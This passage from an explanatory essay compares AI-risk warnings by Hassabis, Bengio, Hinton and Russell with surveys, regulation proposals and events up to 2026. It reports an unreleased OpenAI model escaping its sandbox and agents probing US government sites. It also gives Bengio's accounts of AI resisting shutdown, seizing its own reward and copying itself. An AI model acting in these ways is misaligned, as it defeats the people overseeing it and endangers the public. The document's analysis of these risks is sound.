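Besides a panel, Hassabis hoped for an AI safety counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly, and eventually a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Only the last of these would directly help to solve the problem in the payoff table, since its inspectors could tell each side whether the other was keeping its word. About a week after the interview, the Bletchley summit agreed on a panel of experts, similar to his first and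 mildest proposal.

Hassabis's proposals could be criticised as self-interested, because he ran a company that the proposed bodies would oversee. A company as large as Google can afford licences and inspections that might ruin a start-up, and a scientific panel would cost it almost nothing while governments put off binding rules. Roeland Decorte, who runs a small AI company, had complained to Taylor in September that the same large corporations, academics and politicians always discussed regulation without founders like him. Hassabis also welcomed a $10 million safety fund from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Russell's testimony, eight organisations had raised 2,000 times that amount, $20 billion, to develop AGI in the first three months of the year.

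Russell, who had no AI company to protect, asked for tougher rules than Hassabis did. Inspectors would also have had access to Google DeepMind, which is an odd thing for Hassabis to request purely for commercial advantage. Suspicion about commercial motives is more useful for judging details, such as who pays the regulator and who sits on its board, than for deciding whether to have one.

Hassabis published a plan for regulating AI in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by the industry and polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, for tests of their ability to deceive people or help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Once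 the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from. If the dangers grew, the watchdog could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

This proposal went well beyond a scientific panel, and its second stage resembles what Russell had asked the Senate for in 2023. The industry would pay for the watchdog, but most of its board members would be independent. Hassabis had also given up on starting with an international body. He told Axios that he wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year and that the Trump administration's response had been "very positive".

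### Pauses, pledges and limits in 2026

The six-month pause across the industry never took place. Three years later, OpenAI stopped some of its training on its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published by TIME in August, reported that the company had paused work on its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, dates the first halt to July, after a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face, and reports a second in late September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

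Russell's list of forbidden behaviours included breaking into other computers. Under his proposals, a regulator would have decided what happened next and could have fined the company, but in 2026 OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. The episode also shows a gap in his plan, because a model that is not yet on sale cannot be removed from the market. His proposal to register large training runs comes closer to covering such a case.

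Donald Trump, the US president, opposed any general slowdown. Condon reports that he had just agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Tegmark had hoped that fear of losing control would bring the two governments together, but it had led only to the agreement to share information.

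On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord was voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was still considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Without penalties, audits help only if companies trust the results and prefer joint restraint to winning alone.

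In November, Sam Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed something closer to Tegmark's demand. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and would pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argued, as Tegmark had, that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind. But Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

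They suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would promise not to go below a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

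Perplexity has an advantage over the amount of training computation as a yardstick. As methods improve, the same computation produces a more capable model, and perplexity reflects at least part of that improvement. But scores from different companies are hard to compare, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, partly because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in ten, while another treats the word as a single token and gives it a probability of one in a hundred. Both have predicted the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 10 on it and the second has a perplexity of 100.

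Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Mowshowitz had already objected that loss misses at least half the picture, because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models that way. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own scores on this measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years of progress separated the two models.

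## How the warnings compare with testimony, surveys and later events

### What Bengio told the Senate

The Guardian published little from Bengio in 2023, but he set out his case in writing for the US Senate twice that year. In July, he told a subcommittee that human-level AI, which would match or exceed people on most cognitive tasks, could arrive within "a few years to a couple of decades" (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). He had previously expected it to take between a few decades and a century. He worried most about it arriving within five years, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need longer to prepare.

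*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December, gives a looser range, "a few years to a few decades". He had not necessarily changed his mind, because this range was for AGI, which he defined as autonomous and able to match people in most or all knowledge work, and he presented it as covering Hinton's and LeCun's views as well as his own. Improve the News gives the same date for his remark about losing control in five to 20 years, which it credits to the Guardian. The remark is not in the written statement, but he could have made it aloud at the forum, in which case the Guardian may not have interviewed him.

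A newspaper could have quoted either range accurately but omitted the definition and the earlier estimate. Bengio also had room to describe disagreements, writing in July that Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought AI still lacked parts of reasoning. But a prepared statement is also advocacy, with no reporter to press for a number. Bengio thanked 20 people for comments on the July text, including Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had released the Statement on AI Risk, so the wording may not be entirely Bengio's.

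Bengio's argument about loss of control began with the difference between a machine's ability and its goals. He compared setting a goal to drafting a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so one party can follow the letter of a contract while defeating its purpose. A machine could do the same, even if it understood what people meant. It might also conclude that it could not reach its goal if somebody switched it off, which is Hinton's point about sub-goals. People tend to close loopholes only after something has exploited them, and Bengio thought they might get only a few chances to do so with a superhuman system.

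In December he added other routes to the same result. Somebody might deliberately tell a machine to preserve itself above all else, an act he wanted to make a crime. A system that learns from rewards might take control from its operators to reward itself. Organisations might also gradually hand decisions to machines because machines are cheaper and their rivals are doing it. He admitted that anyone's confidence about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory has a limit, but he called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He gave no probability of extinction in either document.

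In July, Bengio asked senators whether it would be "impossible" for a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account to copy itself, earn money or recruit criminals. The difficulty of ruling these things out does not make them likely, but it is a better argument for requiring evidence from developers, his main request in December. Companies building potentially catastrophic systems would have to show that the systems were safe before full training and deployment, following the drug-approval model that Tegmark also favoured. The regulator would hold a one-way off-switch and decide whether a company could release a powerful model openly.

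His July list also included licences, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a treaty with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wanted very advanced systems that might develop their own goals, such as those using reinforcement learning, to be strictly regulated or banned until there was clear evidence that they were safe. The industry kept using reinforcement learning, which has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

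### What Hinton, Bengio and Russell agreed on

In October 2023, Russell, Bengio, Hinton and 21 colleagues published a short consensus paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They wrote that people must take seriously the possibility of AI outperforming them in many critical domains "within this decade or the next", or by the end of the 2030s, but that they did not know how long the abilities AI still lacked would take to develop.

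The paper warns that without enough caution, people may lose control of autonomous systems, the resulting harms could escalate, and this could end in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity". This conditional warning is milder than the "significant chance" Hinton had mentioned to Lazarus, as one would expect from a text that two dozen people had to accept.

Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Hinton had suggested on PBS that the share should be closer to half. Bengio's group also wanted governments to be ready to pause the development of exceptionally capable systems that showed worrying abilities. This proposal is closer to the pause Tegmark described to the Guardian in September than to the industry-wide halt Hinton had called unrealistic.

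### Whether they were typical of their field

The best evidence on what other researchers thought comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran that same October. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

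In one question, the researchers asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

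Bengio's forecast was much earlier than the survey's. In his August essay, he gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043, while the average respondent gave that period less than 40%. The gap is partly due to definitions, because Bengio's machine only has to match people on most cognitive tasks, while the survey's has to beat them at everything, including physical work.

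Small changes in wording moved the survey's dates a long way. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% point fell in 2116 instead of 2047, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Respondents asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2047 date is a compromise between these two ways of asking, so it is not precise.

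For extinction, the researchers gave each person one of three similar questions at random. One asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Another version asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. That figure should not be higher than the first, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so no one gave inconsistent answers, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

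Estimates are lower when the question leaves out disempowerment. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked only about AI causing extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The interviewees were therefore more worried than the median researcher, but many researchers shared their concern. Russell had described a problem in which advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Just over half of respondents rated this problem as very important or among the most important in the field. About 70% thought society should give safety research more priority.

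Support for slowing down was much weaker. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% of respondents chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to a pause. Respondents were also less convinced of Hinton's mechanism than of the general danger. The survey listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent considered only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not.

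About 85% of the invited researchers did not answer. If all 15,681 of them thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is anywhere near this large. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This last reason is the most persuasive, because such people had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on the subject. Researchers who find all such forecasting silly may still have ignored the email. The survey may also be biased towards early dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the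 field can achieve.

Strong self-selection appears to raise estimates sharply. Before a public discussion at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same extinction question, and their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

The survey is not fully independent of the people whose views it helps test. Jan Brauner co-wrote both the survey and the October consensus paper, and the survey's acknowledgments thank Tegmark.

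### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that people can always switch off and the other expecting advanced systems to develop drives of their own. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, so the 77% includes many who would not share Hinton's alarm.

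Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence fairly well or better, and those who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

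His own experiment gives the theory little support. Respondents read a short passage, in some cases by Russell, and hardly changed their views, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. LeCun's case also counts against the theory, since he had argued with Russell about instrumental convergence in 2019 and still rejected the conclusion.

### The timelines after three years

The earliest date in Hinton's and Bengio's ranges was 2028, so by December 2026 nobody could say whether they had been right, but researchers could measure progress much better than in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on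 METR's tasks, most of them in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

If that trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, after a little over six more doublings. That would be in the autumn of 2028, near the early end of Hinton's range. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under all the assumptions he tried. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low, so 27 hours might really be 12 or 62, but the autumn 2028 date would move by only about four months either way. He could not test whether METR had used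 more skilled people on its harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time.

A model that can do a year of programming may still be less capable than a person at other tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and a choice of research direction is harder to check than code.

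There are signs that AI progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an unusually close look inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

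Forecasts have moved in the same direction. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Participants had been about right on benchmark scores for 2025, although people who volunteer for such an exercise probably expect rapid progress. So far, the evidence fits Hinton's and Bengio's ranges better than it fits 2047.

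### Why speed does not settle the extinction estimates

An estimate of the chance of extinction by a certain date combines several probabilities. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2054, a 40% chance of escaping control if it arrives and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it escapes. Multiplying these gives 10%. If fast progress convinces that person that superintelligence is 90% likely by 2054, the result rises to 18%, even though they have learned nothing new about control or what an uncontrolled machine would do.

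Hinton's published figures rose by a similar amount. He had spoken of a 10% chance of catastrophe without giving a date. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. The deadline makes this a stronger claim than the higher percentage alone would, since extinction by 2054 cannot be more likely than extinction at any time. Faster progress is a good reason to raise an estimate with a deadline but a weaker reason to raise one without, because an open-ended estimate already includes catastrophes that happen later. Earlier arrival would affect an open-ended estimate only if it left people less time to prepare, which was Bengio's worry about the five-year case.

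Bengio told the Senate that LeCun shared his timeline for AGI, but Field describes LeCun as putting the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero. Knowing exactly when AGI will arrive could not settle their disagreement about the risk. Evidence about whether developers can control AI is more relevant, such as the sandbox escape that led OpenAI to halt some of its training in 2026. The escape showed that a developer's barriers can fail, but OpenAI was still able to stop the training.

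The step from fast progress to superintelligence is uncertain too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings about Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Such acceleration would require a feedback loop in which better models do more research and the research produces better models. A doubling of speed shows that extra research labour has helped so far, but more labour would help less if laboratories ran short of computing power for experiments.

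### The charge of distraction

Some critics said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, an objection that does not depend on timelines or probabilities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of it. Gebru, who had also criticised the pause letter, argued in June 2023 that the people promoting the threat were often the same ones investing in AI companies, and she questioned the credibility of anyone who switched from praising AI to warning about it. The journal *Nature* argued in an editorial that year that doomsday stories encourage countries to race for powerful AI and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

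The Guardian probably published this criticism as well. Swoboda and colleagues cite Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, who contrasted doomsday scenarios with "immediate" and "tangible" risks in connection with the Bletchley summit. They give Milmo as the source for both Gomez's remarks and Hassabis's comparison with the IPCC.

Gebru's suspicion applies more to Hassabis and Altman, who ran AI companies, than to Hinton, who had just left one, or to Bengio and Russell. A speaker's motives also do not determine whether the danger is real.

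Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that the warnings distract from present harms. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment and also caused the growth in worry. Politicians kept working on current problems. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. This evidence is useful, but it cannot show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the reply, works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which is on one side of the dispute.

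Bengio and colleagues had answered the criticism in their October paper by arguing that people need not choose between addressing present and future harms, since the two often have similar causes. Bengio had given an example in his July testimony, where he described face-recognition software that performs worse on Black people as a case of misalignment, the same failure he feared in superhuman machines. But money and researchers' time are limited, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might greatly help people whom AI treats unfairly today but do nothing to prevent a loss of control.
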